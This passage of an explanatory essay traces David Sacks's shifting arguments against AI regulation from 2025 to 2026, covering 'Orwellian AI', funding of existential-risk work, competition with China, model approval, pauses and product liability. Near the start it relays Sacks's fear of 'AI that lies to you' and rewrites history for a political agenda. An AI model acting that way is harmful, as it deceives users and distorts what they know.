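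Sacks's other argument concerns state control of speech. He said on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast that "woke AI" was too mild a name for the problem. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him as preferring "Orwellian AI", which he described as "AI that lies to you" and rewrites history to suit a political agenda. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarises the Republican argument that state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" push companies to build political bias into their models. It also gives the opposing view that blocking these laws leaves people exposed to discrimination and error.

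This is a reasonable fear about laws that govern what a chatbot may say. Testing whether a model can break into a bank is different because officials don't have to judge anyone's opinions. But an agency that can block models for security reasons could use that power to threaten a company whose chatbot annoys the president. The risk exists under either party. Republicans wanted the federal government to require "ideologically neutral" models, and officials would then have to decide what counts as neutral.

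Governments can also use such power without a new agency. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily moved to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Kahn reports that the British government then began to examine how losing access to the best American models would affect Britain. A law that specified when officials may block a model and let courts review their decisions might restrain them more than no law would. Sacks would probably reply that officials seldom give up a power once they have it.

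### How his reasons changed

Sacks had not always dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. In 2024 he called AGI "a potential successor species". Around the start of June 2025, two months before the post, the hosts of *All-In* repeatedly accepted that AI posed an existential risk, and there was no sign that Sacks disagreed. The hosts sometimes seemed to mean AI's effect on jobs, and they said the risks were real but had not arrived yet. Sacks's August post is therefore best read as a claim that the danger was distant and that the people predicting it were unreliable.

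Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that in November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase similar to one he had used before GPT-5 came out. For this claim, he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors in effective altruism, above all the foundation Open Philanthropy. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, he cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought that AI would do more good than harm.

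The survey shows a difference between two countries but not its cause. The Chinese government's control over much of what its citizens read about AI may be one reason. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the donors paid to publicise. Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and wanted people to enjoy AI's benefits. Funding from rich donors doesn't make a warning false, just as Sacks's own investments don't make him wrong.

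By January 2026 Sacks was putting more weight on China. Trump had signed an executive order in December to weaken state AI laws, and Sacks told an audience in Davos that 1,200 such laws could make America "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He called the pessimists' attitude a "self-inflicted injury".

Sacks's move in March to the president's council of science advisers changed his message very little. Reuters reported that as co-chair he could make recommendations on technology beyond AI. *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that Trump had already chosen him in December 2024 to lead that council. He therefore lost one of the two titles Trump had picked him for but kept a formal way to advise the president.

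When the Chinese model Kimi K3 was released in July, Sacks wrote "This is concerning", Axios reported. In 2025 he had considered it healthy that rivals kept overtaking one another. The two reactions are consistent if he cares mainly about competition between American companies, and his post had praised five of them for helping America to win. But he opposed regulation in both situations. He saw no need to panic and regulate when American companies were comfortably ahead, and after a Chinese company caught up, he argued that regulation was how America would "lose the AI race".

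Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and calls for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests. But no such approval system existed, so this kind of regulation cannot have helped Kimi catch up. Marcus made the same objection that summer in *An open letter to David Sacks*, arguing that China was closing the gap, but not because America had too much regulation. He thought the United States should at least consider working with China instead of starting a new cold war. Sacks's argument is stronger as a warning about the future, since a slow approval process could delay American companies by months they can no longer spare.

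He also now described AI as much more powerful. In the Fox Business interview he called AI "the new climate change", meaning a supposed catastrophe with "very little evidence to support it", but he admitted that Anthropic's Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon". Kahn reports that in August 2026 Sacks attacked the idea of "a DMV for AI". He expected AI models to wait for testing the way Americans queue for driving licences at their state's Department of Motor Vehicles. He added that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

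In 2025 Sacks argued that the fears were exaggerated because AGI was "overhyped". A year later he argued that AI is so powerful that no government or company should be allowed to control access to it. The later argument may be better, but it makes AI harder to compare with ordinary technology, since people do not usually say that a cyber weapon is safest when everyone has one. Sacks did not quite say that either. He wanted to address risks "in a targeted way", but did not specify how.

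In September Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development, and Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him as saying that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. He refused to support an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", or an approval process that would replace product liability. The day after Constantin's article, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

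His advice was harder to follow than it sounds. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the companies from agreeing on a pause. If each has to decide alone, the first to stop loses ground in the leapfrogging Sacks described. A company two months ahead that pauses for six will be four months behind when it resumes.

Product liability is a more serious alternative, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. From 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless. This will apply alongside the EU's AI Act, which places duties on frontier developers. The threat of a lawsuit works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than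 it owns and money cannot compensate people who have died. A severe pandemic can cost many trillions of dollars, while investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

When Amodei presented his proposals on 30 November, Sacks again called them "regulatory capture". OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own that day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control. All three companies could afford strict rules, so their agreement does not refute Sacks. But his theory explains less well the views of the employees described by VandeHei and Allen. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones, which would cost their employers a great deal of money.

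Sacks seems never to have said publicly whether he thinks the August 2025 post has held up. He still opposes requiring AI companies to seek government approval. He says he is open to evidence of a real problem but has not explained what evidence would change his mind.
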